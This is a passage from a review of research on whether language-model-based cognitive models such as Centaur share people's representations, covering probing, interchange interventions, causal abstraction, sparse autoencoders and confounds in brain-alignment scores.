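| Choices and minimal instructions only | −0.26 |

The networks therefore needed the details of what participants saw and won, though probably less than the figures suggest. A negative R means that the network did worse than guessing, so the altered text must have led it to wrong predictions as well as depriving it of information. The networks had never trained on such text. Training new networks on it would show how much the choices alone can predict.

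Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. This made almost no difference to predictions of odd-one-out choices from the THINGS dataset, where the trials are independent. It did affect predictions in an experiment where people chose between money now and money later, with each offer depending on the person's previous answer.

A network that ignored the trees could not represent them as people do. These tests show that Oh and Gobet's networks use the trees, and that Centaur probably does too. But two systems can use the same information in different forms, so we still don't know whether the networks represent the trees in a human-like way.

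### Predicting a choice and making one

In most of these tests, the network is given the participant's actual earlier choices before it predicts her next one. Namazova and colleagues explain why a model can do well at this without behaving like a person. Suppose a participant choosing between two slot machines repeats her last choice 90% of the time. A model that uses only this tendency scores 0.33, far better than guessing. If the better machine becomes the worse one halfway through, the participant soon switches, and the model mispredicts only a few choices. When the model plays by itself, however, it does not adapt to the change, because its choices do not depend on rewards.

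Binz and colleagues had checked for this problem by letting Centaur play three tasks by itself. In the horizon task, one of the slot-machine tasks in CogBench, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored the less familiar machine about as much as they did. In the two-step task, it produced the same range of strategies as people, from purely model-free to purely model-based.

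Namazova and colleagues found less resemblance between Centaur and people. In one task, one machine paid out 80% of the time and another 20%, and the odds swapped after 50 choices. Centaur predicted the choices of a simulated learner better than Llama did, but adapted less well than Llama when it played by itself. In some runs it never switched. In the horizon task, people behave differently with one choice left than with six, and Centaur did not reproduce this difference. They also tested Centaur on a card-sorting task that it had not trained on, in which the rule changes without warning. Centaur made far more errors than people, both by keeping to the old rule and by abandoning the right one.

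The two results for the horizon task are compatible, because Centaur can match people's average score without changing its behaviour between conditions the way people do. These changes are better evidence than the score of whether Centaur learns from rewards by the same process as people, because psychologists designed the task to measure them. If Centaur does use the same process, it should show the same changes when it plays by itself.

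### Behaviour without cognition

In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur is on the way to a unified model of behaviour without cognition. A theory of cognition has to specify mechanisms, and Centaur specifies none. A theory should also rule some behaviour out. No serious theory of memory is compatible with people remembering long lists of words better than short ones, but a network could learn this pattern as easily as the real one if the training data contained it.

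One result from Binz and colleagues seems to answer this objection. In a study of economic games, Centaur predicted people's moves with 64% accuracy but an artificial agent's with only 35%, and the original human participants had shown the same difference. So the trained network does not fit everything equally well. But Orr and colleagues' point also applies to the training method, which might have fitted the agent just as well if the training data had come from agents.

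Centaur can also behave in some ways that a theory of human memory would rule out. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. O'Grady (2025), in a news article for *Science*, reports that critics complain it recalls too many digits and responds faster than people can.

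In *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) deny that Centaur is general at all. They hold that a general model must perform well on tasks that differ in structure, which includes the procedure a participant uses. They imagine a demon that can describe any task perfectly and compare it with any other. The demon finds that Centaur always uses the same procedure, reading a text and producing the next piece of it. It therefore concludes that the two experiments in every one of the 12,720 pairs of Psych-101 experiments are the same task for Centaur.

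This argument describes people in more detail than Centaur. The demon can identify the program a person uses for each task, but it describes Centaur's procedure only as a pass through the network. At that level of detail, a person also does the same thing in every experiment, which is to read a screen and press a key. Centaur might perform different computations in different experiments, and researchers would have to study its activations to find out.

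Orr and colleagues argue more convincingly that Centaur is reading a story about someone taking part in the experiments, rather than taking part itself. A psychologist can predict that a participant will forget a word without forgetting it herself. Likewise, a network might represent how participants behave without having the mental states that produce the behaviour.

Both arguments by Orr and colleagues are mainly about explanation. Binz and colleagues concede part of the first, since they say the next step is to translate Centaur into a unified theory, which implies that it is not one yet. But a network could represent a task as people do even if nobody could explain how.

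Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, address shared representation more directly. They use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring that an artificial system has human-like mechanisms because its outputs match people's. They gave other language models information about the structure of the two-step task, without training them on the task, and these models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, with some of the differences not statistically significant. Models without fine-tuning on the task also matched brain scans closely.

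Models can therefore fit people's choices in this task well without being fine-tuned on human choices, so Centaur's fit is weak evidence that fine-tuning gave it human-like mechanisms. Centaur and people may still represent the task similarly. The other models had also learned from human writing, so all of them might share something with people. The case against Centaur would be stronger if a model shown to work differently from people predicted their choices equally well.

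### Finding what a theory is missing

A network can help explain behaviour even if it is not an explanation itself. When a cognitive model predicts a choice badly, the theory may be missing something or the choice may have been random, and the researcher cannot tell which from the choice alone. In 2020, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths proposed using a network to separate these cases, a method they called scientific regret minimization. The researcher trains a network on a large number of choices, finds the choices that the network predicts much better than the cognitive model does, and looks for what they have in common.

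Suppose a theory predicts that people will choose option A half the time in each of two problems. In the first problem, they do. The theory predicts many individual choices poorly, but no network can predict them better. In the second problem, 90% of people choose A, and a network that has learned this has an average log-likelihood per choice 0.37 higher than the theory's (using natural logs), so the researcher should work on the second problem.

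Oh and Gobet describe a 2023 study in which Kuperwajs and colleagues trained networks on 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million players of the board game 4-in-a-row. The networks helped the researchers find systematic failures in a cognitive model of how players search for good moves. They could not have detected these failures from the raw data alone.

The method usually needs a large dataset for each experiment, but Binz and colleagues used Centaur to apply it to an experiment with fewer than 100 participants. Participants chose between two products after seeing which of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated each one positively. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, generated the hypothesis that people choose the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. As a formal model, this strategy scored 181.7 on the Akaike information criterion, where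 lower is better, compared with 72.5 for Centaur.

Binz and colleagues examined the ten choices with the largest gaps. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings but the support of a more reliable expert. The researchers therefore replaced the two-stage rule with a weighted average of two sets of expert weights:

w = σ·(1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125) + (1 − σ)·(1, 1, 1, 1).

The first set of weights strongly favours the more reliable experts, and the second counts every expert equally. Suppose only the best expert likes product A and only the two worst like product B. B wins by 2 to 1 with equal weights, but A wins by 1 to 0.375 with the first set. In the combined model, A scores 1 and B scores 2 − 1.625σ, so A wins if σ is above about 0.62. This model's misfit was 71.7, as low as Centaur's, and a reader can see how it works.

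Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine two rules of thumb rather than simply adding up weighted ratings, but their new model is also a weighted sum. If σ is 0.5, for example, the weights are 1, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.56. The original study had considered a weighted sum with fixed weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so the improvement may come from letting the weights vary between participants. Binz and colleagues also appear to have evaluated the new model partly on the choices that suggested it, so it needs a test on new participants. Centaur helped them find a better model, but the model's success does not show which mental process people use.

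Oh and Gobet propose also using such networks to estimate the noise ceiling. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing people's responses to the same item, but this is often impossible in a learning experiment because participants seldom have the same history of choices and rewards. A network trained on data from thousands of participants can provide an estimate instead. Its score is only a lower limit on how predictable people are, because a better network might predict them more accurately.

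### How large the network needs to be

Oh and Gobet trained 14 networks, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101. Training on human choices improved the scores of eight closely comparable networks on new participants in the same experiments by an average of 0.19, about ten times the 0.02 gained by increasing size from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. A network with 0.6 billion parameters matched their reproduction of Centaur when the smaller network's correction matrices had 32 columns and rows instead of 8. Each doubling of the data helped less than the one before.

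Network size mattered more on 18 unfamiliar experiments from outside Psych-101. The eight networks scored between 0.79 and 1.03 on these, compared with 0.51 to 0.54 on Psych-101, and the largest network in each family did best. Only three of the 14 networks beat a 14-billion-parameter network that had not been trained on human choices. Binz and colleagues had found a similar limitation in Minitaur, their 8-billion-parameter version of Centaur.

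Estimating a noise ceiling in a familiar experiment therefore doesn't require a very large model, but a small model's estimate may be far too low for a new kind of experiment. Oh and Gobet did not test whether a network needs to learn from text first, since even their smallest networks had done so. Training the same networks on Psych-101 from random starting weights would test this.

The results also make it harder to infer from a good prediction score that a network shares people's representations. Networks of very different sizes predict familiar experiments almost equally well, but they may represent the tasks differently. Researchers could test this by comparing the geometry of the networks' representations on the same trials. If the geometries differed substantially, they could not all match people's.

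## Cognitive-model variables located and altered inside networks

Comparing geometries can show that two networks represent a task differently, but not which parts of their activations produce their choices. A cognitive model allows a more direct test because it specifies variables, such as the value V that a learner assigns to a slot machine. A researcher can look for each variable in a network's activations, change it, and check whether the network's behaviour changes as the model predicts. This is the strictest test of whether the network uses the model's variables, but it doesn't show whether people run the same process.

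### Present in the activations or used by the network

Researchers usually look for a variable by training a probe, a simple decoder that predicts the variable from the activations. Suppose a network playing a slot-machine game only repeats its last choice. A probe might still recover V from the activations, because the game's text lists every past reward, but changing V would not affect the choices. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) distinguishes establishing that a property is present, which a probe does, from the causal claim that the network uses it.

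Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, measured the gap between the two by extending the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model. In that model, a judge sees only cues to the truth, and can go wrong because the cues are uninformative or because she weights them badly. Researchers have to infer a person's use of cues from her judgments, but in a language model they can examine an intermediate step. Laubrock therefore used two lenses in series. The first turns the cues in a text into a representation, and the second turns the representation into an answer.

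Laubrock studied six language models before and after post-training, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. In one task, the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Laubrock measured how well they could tell the difference using d′, which is 0 at chance. A judge with a d′ of 1.35, given one text of each kind, would correctly tell which was which 83% of the time.

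Probes distinguished AI texts from human texts with a median d′ of 1.35 for chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' own answers were often near chance and sometimes well below it, as with Qwen3, which had a d′ of −1.01 for newspaper segments after post-training. Features typical of AI texts must have pushed the answers towards "human", because a general bias towards that answer would affect all texts equally and could not make d′ negative. Post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by 0.34 on average.

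The high probe scores provide little evidence about the networks themselves, because classifiers based on word frequencies did as well or better. A second task is more informative because it requires a model to combine a fact with a negation, as in "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Even before post-training, probes separated true from false statements perfectly in OLMo 2 and Apertus, but the d′ of the models' answers was only 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, d′ rose to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and to 4.54 for Apertus, the highest value the test could measure.

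To locate this improvement, Laubrock ran the same prompt through both versions of each model and copied activations from the fine-tuned version into the original. On a subset of the statements, copying only the activations for the tokens after the statement, at layer 16 of 32, raised d′ from 0.63 to 3.26 in OLMo 2 and from −0.87 to 4.15 in Apertus. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how the models used the statement to answer. Copying the activations for the statement itself at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement in OLMo 2, so fine-tuning had also changed that model's representation of the statement. In Apertus, copying the statement's activations transferred at most 23% of the improvement at any layer tested.

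A small amount of training can determine how a model uses what it represents. Laubrock fine-tuned the original OLMo 2 on 20,000 conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of whether a person or an AI had written a news text. The extra judgments raised d′ on new news texts from −0.30 to 4.28. On chat messages they lowered it from 0.04 to −0.58, because AI-written news and AI-written chat differ from human writing in different ways. So when a model's answers differ from people's, the cause may be how it was trained to answer the question, rather than that it lacks the relevant representation.

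Laubrock also cites a 2026 study by Gurnee and colleagues, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which identified a small subspace of representations that a model can put into words. Post-training shapes what this subspace contains. The title refers to a theory of human consciousness in which most mental processes run separately and a small amount of information at a time becomes available to all of them, including speech. Being reportable is only part of that theory, so if the subspace is a full workspace, changing its contents should also affect the model's reasoning and decisions when it reports nothing.

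### Interchange interventions

In an interchange intervention, a researcher tests whether a network uses a variable by replacing the variable's value with one from another run of the same network. For a learner that follows the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.3, the test has four steps.

1. Run the network on a first history of choices and rewards, after which the cognitive model has V = 0.5. The next reward is 1, so the updated value should be 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65.
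2. Run the network on a second history, after which V = 0.2, and record the activations thought to hold V.
3. Repeat the first run, but replace those activations with the recorded ones before the reward arrives. Leave everything else as it was.
4. Make the same change in the cognitive model. The updated value should now be 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.44.

If the other machine is worth 0.5 and the softmax rule has τ = 5, the probability of choosing the first machine should fall from 68% to 43%. If the network's choices don't change, it does not use these activations as the model uses V. The choices might also change by the wrong amount. For example, if the network calculated the prediction error (the reward minus V) before the replacement, the updated value would be 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.35.

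Even the correct result would not show that the network calculates prediction errors. The delta rule is equivalent to the weighted average 0.7V + 0.3r, so a network could also reach 0.44 by calculating that average directly, without representing an error. To tell the two apart, the researcher could replace only the activations thought to hold the error. In the second history, a reward of 1 produces an error of 0.8, so if the network uses prediction errors, moving that error into the first run should give 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.74.

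When every intervention of this kind has matching effects in the model and the network, the model is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

τ(Run(L with intervention i)) = Run(H with intervention ω(i)).

L is the low-level system, here the network, and H is the high-level model. The mapping τ (unrelated to the softmax parameter) translates states of the network into values of the model's variables, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the model. Changing the network and translating the resulting state with τ should give the same result as translating the change with ω and running the model with it.

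The mapping can leave out many of the network's details. Geiger and colleagues describe a thirteen-unit network that takes four binary inputs and outputs whether two comparisons agree: whether the first input equals the second, and whether the third equals the fourth. No single unit represents "the first two inputs are equal". One unit holds the first input minus the second if this is positive, another holds the second minus the first if that is positive, and the inputs are equal when both units hold the same value. Four other units correspond to no variable in the high-level model.

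In larger networks a variable may be spread over thousands of units that also carry other information. Suppose a network stores V as the sum of two units and something else as their difference. The units hold 4 and 2 in the first run, and 1 and 3 in the second. Copying both values from the second run into the first would change the difference as well as the sum. Setting the units to 3 and 1 instead gives the sum from the second run and keeps the difference from the first. Distributed alignment search, developed by Geiger and others, learns which directions in the activation space to exchange in this way. Its usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of replacements after which the network gives the answer the high-level model predicts.

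Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used the method to compare several accounts of how GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, adds three numbers X, Y and Z. They had fine-tuned it to do this perfectly for numbers from 1 to 10. One account says that the network first calculates X + Y and then adds Z. If this is right, moving the network's value for X + Y from a run on 5 + 2 + 8 into a run on 2 + 3 + 4 should produce 7 + 4 = 11, which is the answer to neither sum.

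Up to layer 4, the method could exchange each of the three numbers separately, so GPT-2 had apparently not yet added any of them. By layer 11, it could exchange only the total. Between these layers, a model that first adds X and Y fitted better than models that start with either of the other pairs, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right, but none of the three was fully accurate. Pîslar and colleagues conclude that the same layer represents different quantities for different inputs. They therefore combine several models and use the input to choose which one applies. The combination can also leave some inputs unexplained, which makes it more accurate but less informative.

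### Prediction errors in a language model

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, searched for prediction errors in Llama 3 70B. They looked for temporal-difference (TD) errors, which extend the delta rule to sequences of actions:

δ = r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Q-learning is an algorithm that updates its values using the error r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a). Q(s, a) is the reward a learner expects in the long run from taking action a in state s. The reward just received is r, the new state is s′, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose a move worth 0.5 earns nothing but leads to a state where the best action is worth 0.8. If γ is 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22, so the learner raises the move's value even though the move earned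 no reward.

A layer of Llama represents each piece of text with 8,192 numbers, and one concept is usually spread over many of them. To separate the concepts, Demircan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder for each of Llama's 80 blocks. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation pattern from a few features, because a penalty on feature activity keeps most of them at or near zero. The researchers compared these features with the errors of a Q-learning model.

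The first task was a simplified two-step task, in which one choice leads to a second choice that earns a reward. Llama learned to earn more than chance, and Q-learning predicted its choices better than a model based only on immediate rewards. The best-matching feature, in block 34, correlated with the TD error at 0.58. To test whether Llama used this feature, the researchers set it to zero before each choice, rebuilt the activations from the remaining features and ran the rest of the network. Llama performed significantly worse, and its choices resembled Q-learning less. Zeroing the feature least correlated with the TD error did not reduce this resemblance.

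These results show that the feature contributes to learning, but not that it represents the prediction error. A correlation of 0.58 accounts for only a third of the variance, and a feature that represented the reward itself would also correlate with the error. Llama would also learn worse without such a feature. An interchange intervention could help distinguish the two explanations by replacing the feature's value after a surprising reward with its value after a fully expected one. When a reward is fully expected, the reward is high but the error is zero, so the replacement should stop the learning only if the feature represents the error.

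Another of their experiments had no rewards. Llama read a sequence of 401 names generated by a random walk among 15 linked places, grouped into three communities of five, and predicted each next name. A learner could count how often each place follows each other place. It could also use TD errors to learn a successor representation, which records how often to expect each place in the future, with less weight on later visits. Llama's features matched the successor representation better than they matched the counts (maximum correlations of 0.62 and 0.49). They also matched its TD errors much better than they matched the counting model's surprise signal (0.60 and 0.18).

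Setting the best-matching temporal-difference (TD) feature to zero reduced Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9% on a task where even a perfect learner would get only about one in four right. This is better evidence for TD errors, because reward cannot be the confound and the researchers tested a rival account. However, they trained separate autoencoders for each task, so the results do not show that Llama uses the same error signal across tasks.

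### Attention heads and the recall of word lists

Psychologists often study episodic memory, memory of particular events, by asking people to recall the words on a list in any order. After recalling one word, people tend to recall another that was near it on the list, more often one that came after it than before it. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) compares a standard theory of these patterns with a component of language models.

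The theory is the contextual maintenance and retrieval model (CMR). It proposes that people link each word to a slowly changing mental context:

tᵢ = ρtᵢ₋₁ + βtᵢᴵᴺ.

Here tᵢ is the context after word i, tᵢᴵᴺ is what the word adds to it, β sets how quickly the context changes, and ρ keeps its length at 1. Suppose the list is "light, cat, table, water", each word adds only itself, and β is 0.7, so ρ is about 0.71. "Cat" then has a weight of 0.7 in the context before "table", 0.5 in the context before "water", and none in the context before "light". Recalling "cat" returns it to the current context, which favours "table" most and "water" second. People sometimes also recall words from before "cat", because recalling "cat" can partly restore the context they studied it in. With β = 1, the context contains only the latest word, and the model recalls the list in exact order.

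Language models contain attention heads, components that determine which earlier parts of a text affect how the model processes the current part. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If "light cat" appeared earlier and the model reads "light" again, the head attends to "cat" and makes the model more likely to predict it. Ji-An and colleagues show that one kind of induction head works in two steps that correspond to those of CMR. An earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current word and retrieves its position, as CMR retrieves a word's context. The induction head then uses that position to find the word that followed, as CMR uses the context.

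Researchers gave GPT-2 sequences of random words that appeared twice. When a word was repeated, the strongest induction head attended most to the word that had followed its first occurrence. It attended less to words farther from that occurrence and to words before it, much like human recall. Heads that fitted the contextual maintenance and retrieval (CMR) model of human memory were also common in the middle and late layers of larger language models. Results from removing these heads suggested that they help a model learn from its prompt.

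The forward tendency is weak evidence of a shared memory process, since any component that helps predict the next word has to favour what came next. Removing a head does not show how it works. Another kind of induction head produces the same behaviour without retrieving a position. An earlier head labels each word with the word before it, and the induction head matches the current word against these labels.

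An interchange intervention could show whether a model retrieves positions or uses labels. Suppose "cat" is second in one list and tenth in another. If the model retrieves positions, replacing the position retrieved in the first list with the one from the second should make it predict the eleventh word of the first list. A model that uses labels has no retrieved position to replace. Even if the test showed that the two-step process occurs, the retrieved position would differ from CMR's context, because a language model receives positions as part of its input, whereas CMR builds its context from the words themselves.

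### The causes of jealousy

In *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, Shou and Guan (2026) tested a psychological theory about jealousy of another person's success. In this theory, the other person's superiority triggers jealousy, which is stronger when the area of success matters to one's identity. A baseball player who dreams of pitching should therefore be more jealous of a teammate chosen as pitcher than a player who joined only for course credit would be.

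For each factor, they had the language model Gemini-3-Pro generate 200 pairs of short stories that differed only in that factor, and two researchers screened the pairs. To find a direction for the factor, they subtracted a model's activations for one story in each pair from its activations for the other, then averaged the differences. They removed any overlap between the directions. As a control, they made a direction for whether the story took place on a Tuesday or a Thursday, which should not affect jealousy.

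The results were similar in eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. In the middle and late layers, a weighted sum of superiority and relevance predicted the strength of each model's representation of jealousy, while the weekday had almost no weight. The researchers also changed the models' activations along each direction while the models rated jealousy in new stories. Adding the superiority or relevance direction raised the ratings and subtracting either lowered them, whereas the weekday direction had little effect.

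The weekday control shows that the ratings did not change merely because the activations were disturbed. But the other two directions might make a story more unpleasant in general, which could also raise the ratings. A direction for another unpleasant event, such as bad weather, would have been a stricter control. The researchers also set the size of the changes by hand, which may have pushed the activations outside their normal range. Interchange interventions avoid this problem for single variables by using only values that the network produces on real inputs.

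Shou and Guan describe jealousy in the models as a weighted sum, but also describe relevance as a multiplier, as in the human theory. If relevance multiplies the effect of superiority, it should have no effect when nobody is superior. Their rule for assigning the correct answers has this property, since it sets jealousy to 5 when both factors are present, 2 with superiority alone, and 1 otherwise. A weighted sum would still explain 79% of the variance in these answers if the four combinations were equally common, so a good fit to a sum does not distinguish between the two descriptions.

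They could test this by adding relevance only to stories in which nobody is superior. If the ratings rose, the models would be departing from the theory. The study also compared the models only with the theory's predictions, not with people's ratings of the same stories, so it does not show that the models weight the two factors as people do.

### How flexible the mapping may be

Every interchange intervention depends on a mapping between activations and variables, and the researcher chooses how flexible this mapping can be. Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that sufficiently flexible mappings can align almost any network with almost any algorithm. If so, a successful alignment is weak evidence about how the network works unless something limits the mapping's flexibility.

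An example from Geiger and colleagues shows how this can happen. The task is again to report whether two comparisons agree. One circuit calculates both comparisons and then checks whether they agree. Another stores only the result of the first comparison and the final answer, without separately calculating whether the third and fourth inputs are equal. However, a researcher can define a new variable that is true when the stored result agrees with the final answer, which happens exactly when the third and fourth inputs are equal. When the second circuit is described using this variable, it has the same structure as the first.

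A flexible mapping can do something similar in a network. As long as a layer's activations still distinguish all the inputs, the mapping can calculate any variable from them, even if the network never does. It can then find activations that correspond to an input with the desired value of that variable. If the network answers that input correctly, it will appear to implement the algorithm, even though the mapping calculated the variable.

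One response is to allow only simple mappings. Muratore and Mathis use linear mappings because a successful non-linear alignment is weaker evidence of a match. This restriction rules out many false matches but may also miss real ones. For example, a network might store two digits as a single quantity, such as 47, and separate them later with a non-linear step. No linear mapping could replace the 4 without affecting the 7.

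A simple mapping also does not guarantee that the network has computed the variable. In the addition study, the total X + Y + Z had perfect interchange accuracy at every layer, including the early ones where GPT-2 had not yet added anything. The mapping was linear, but it could replace all the information about the three numbers at once, in which case the network would give the other run's answer.

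Held-out interventions are another safeguard. The researcher learns the mapping from some pairs of inputs and tests it on others, so a mapping that fits only the first set will fail. Muratore and Mathis give an example with multiple-choice questions, where the variable is the position of the correct option. The first question has options labeled X, C, P and A, and the correct answer is C. The second has options labeled K, B, Q and D, and the correct answer is D. Moving the position from the second question to the first should make the model answer A, whereas copying the answer's letter would make it answer D.

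The researchers could also request an answer directly, without taking activations from a second question, and the model gave that answer in 94.8% of held-out cases. This shows good control of the model's answers, but they note that a change can affect an answer through a pathway unrelated to the variable it is supposed to alter. Tests should therefore also use new kinds of cases. For example, a mapping for V learned from games in which people win money should also work in games in which they lose it.

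The researcher can also give rival algorithms equally flexible mappings and compare their scores. Testing a network with random weights would show how high a score the mapping can achieve by itself. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) treats alignment with an algorithm as necessary but not sufficient for showing that a network implements it. The paper cites a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that one algorithm can correspond to several circuits in a network and one circuit to several algorithms.

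Sun and Toneva therefore compare networks with each other. They make variants of each network that should keep its algorithm, for example by altering parts that do not affect the task. They then test whether a network's representations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. If not, the two networks probably use the same algorithm.

The method was tested on 600 networks, each built to use one of six known algorithms to decide whether a list contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted its members. All the networks were at least 96% accurate, so their answers barely distinguished them. Their representations were then compared on a scale where 1 means that two networks are indistinguishable. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

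Researchers could use this method to test cognitive models by building one set of small networks that categorizes with prototypes and another that uses exemplars, then measuring which set a trained network resembles more. Because the comparison relies on representational similarity, features that a network computes but represents weakly could still make the result misleading. Researchers could check it with an interchange intervention on the variable that distinguishes the two theories, such as the distance to a single remembered example.

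## Brain recordings as a further measurement

Brain recordings can help when several cognitive models fit behaviour equally well, although experimenters cannot replace the value of a variable in a person's brain as they can in a network. For example, a learner who calculates the prediction error r − V and adds 0.3 of it to V makes the same choices as one who takes the weighted average 0.7V + 0.3r. Only the first learner needs to calculate r − V, so finding a signal for it in the brain would be evidence for that process.

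Looking for a cognitive model's variable in brain recordings is called model-based analysis. Researchers can also leave out the cognitive model and predict the recordings from all of a network's activations.

### Looking for a single variable

Many recordings come from functional MRI (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. To look for prediction errors, a researcher fits the delta rule to a participant's choices. The fitted model gives a value V and an error r − V for every trial. Blood flow responds several seconds after the neurons do, so the researcher delays and smooths the series of errors before checking whether it predicts the signal in any voxel.

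A voxel that responded only to reward would also correlate with the error, because errors are larger after rewards. The researcher can separate the two by estimating

signal = b₀ + b₁r + b₂V.

b₂ equals −b₁ if the signal follows the error, and zero if it follows only the reward. Suppose a participant wins 1 point from a machine worth 0.9 and later 1 point from a machine worth 0.2. The errors are 0.1 and 0.8, so an error signal would be eight times as large after the second win, while a reward signal would be the same both times. In the 1990s, neuroscientists found the error pattern in monkeys' dopamine neurons, which fire more after an unexpected reward than after one the animal has learned to expect.

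The same equation works for a network and could help determine whether the feature Demircan and colleagues found in Llama represents prediction errors or only rewards. If a brain region and a network feature both rose with reward and fell with expectation, people and the network would appear to share a particular step in learning, even if their representations differed in other ways. An interchange intervention could then test whether the network uses the signal. To test whether the brain uses it, researchers have to rely on rarer evidence, such as the effects of drugs that alter dopamine.

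### How a prediction score works

To predict recordings directly, a researcher gives a network the same text that people read and extracts the activations at one layer. Ridge regression finds weights that predict each voxel's signal from these activations in part of the data, and the researcher tests the predictions on the rest. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, calculate the score as

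R² = 1 − MSE_network / MSE_mean.

MSE_network is the mean squared error of the network's predictions, and MSE_mean is the error from always predicting the average of the training data. If MSE_network is 0.97 and MSE_mean is 1, the score is 0.03. GPT2-XL, a 2019 language model with 1.5 billion parameters, scored about 0.03 on fMRI recordings of people reading short passages.

The score is low partly because fMRI is noisy, so researchers often divide scores like this by a noise ceiling. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues reported that GPT2-XL reached 100% of the ceiling on one dataset, and they took this as evidence that the brain also predicts upcoming words. Binz and colleagues used prediction scores to argue that training on human choices made Centaur more like the brain.

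High-dimensional features make the score hard to interpret. Each layer of GPT2-XL has 1,600 features, but the larger of the two passage experiments had only 384 sentences. With more weights than sentences, a regression can fit its training data closely whatever the features are. The score therefore depends on the held-out sentences, which are a fair test only if they share nothing with the training sentences except the language.

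### Drift, position and length

Schrimpf and colleagues assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so sentences from one passage could be in both. Brain signals drift slowly for reasons that have little to do with the text. If a participant is drowsy and her signal is low throughout a passage, a regression trained on the first, second and fourth sentences can predict a low signal for the third from any features the four sentences share.

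Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, built a baseline that contains no information about language. It gives each passage its own features and neighbouring sentences similar values. With random splits, it predicted the recordings about as well as GPT2-XL or better in all three datasets from the 2021 study. For the passages, it accounted for more than 80% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained.

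When the researchers held out whole passages, the baseline necessarily scored zero, and GPT2-XL scored lower than with random splits but still above zero. The change also affected which networks and layers seemed most like the brain. GPT2-XL's early and late layers had predicted the passage recordings best with random splits, but its middle layers did best with whole passages held out. Models that read from left to right no longer consistently outperformed others, though models that represent words in context still did better than fixed word vectors.

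Holding out whole passages does not remove every confound. Feghhi and colleagues used this stricter split to compare GPT2-XL with simpler features. Each combined score in the table is for the best combination that includes the last feature named.

| Features | R², experiment 1 | R², experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence position and length | 0.013 | 0.031 |
| Position, length and fixed word vectors | 0.025 | 0.040 |
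| Position, length, word vectors, word senses and syntax | 0.027 | 0.043 |
| GPT2-XL alone | 0.032 | 0.037 |
| All of these features and GPT2-XL | 0.032 | 0.045 |

Feghhi and colleagues found that position, length and fixed word vectors, in the best combination for each voxel, accounted for 81% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the first experiment and 90% in the second. Position and length alone accounted for nearly everything that an untrained GPT2-XL explained. Other researchers had taken the untrained network's surprisingly high score as a sign that its architecture is brain-like. Word position accounted for 82% of what the trained network explained in recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface, made while people read sentences word by word.

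These overlaps do not prove that the match is trivial. Feghhi and colleagues note that the position signal in the electrode recordings probably relates to how people build up the meaning of a sentence. If activity rises as meaning accumulates, a network that represents the meaning and a program that counts words will both predict it. Recordings of people reading lists of unrelated words could separate the effect of word position from that of sentence meaning, because the words have positions but form no sentence. Fixed word vectors also capture some meaning, so people and networks may share information about individual words even where the score provides little evidence about how they combine words.

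Some results are harder to explain by position or length. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* compares language models' representations of picture captions with activity in people's visual areas. Representations of whole captions matched the activity better than averaged representations of their individual words did, so relations between the words contributed to the match. Parra (2026) reports in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* that correlations with brain activity persist when the networks' features are reduced to fewer dimensions, and that these correlations are specific to models trained on human language.

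Even a reliable match between a model and brain recordings may reveal little about the processes behind it. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) finds that language models predict the brain activity of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. But neither the models' surprisal nor the number of dimensions their activations occupy explained which layers predicted that activity best. This is evidence against next-word prediction or compression as the main reason for the match.

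### Four requirements instead of one score

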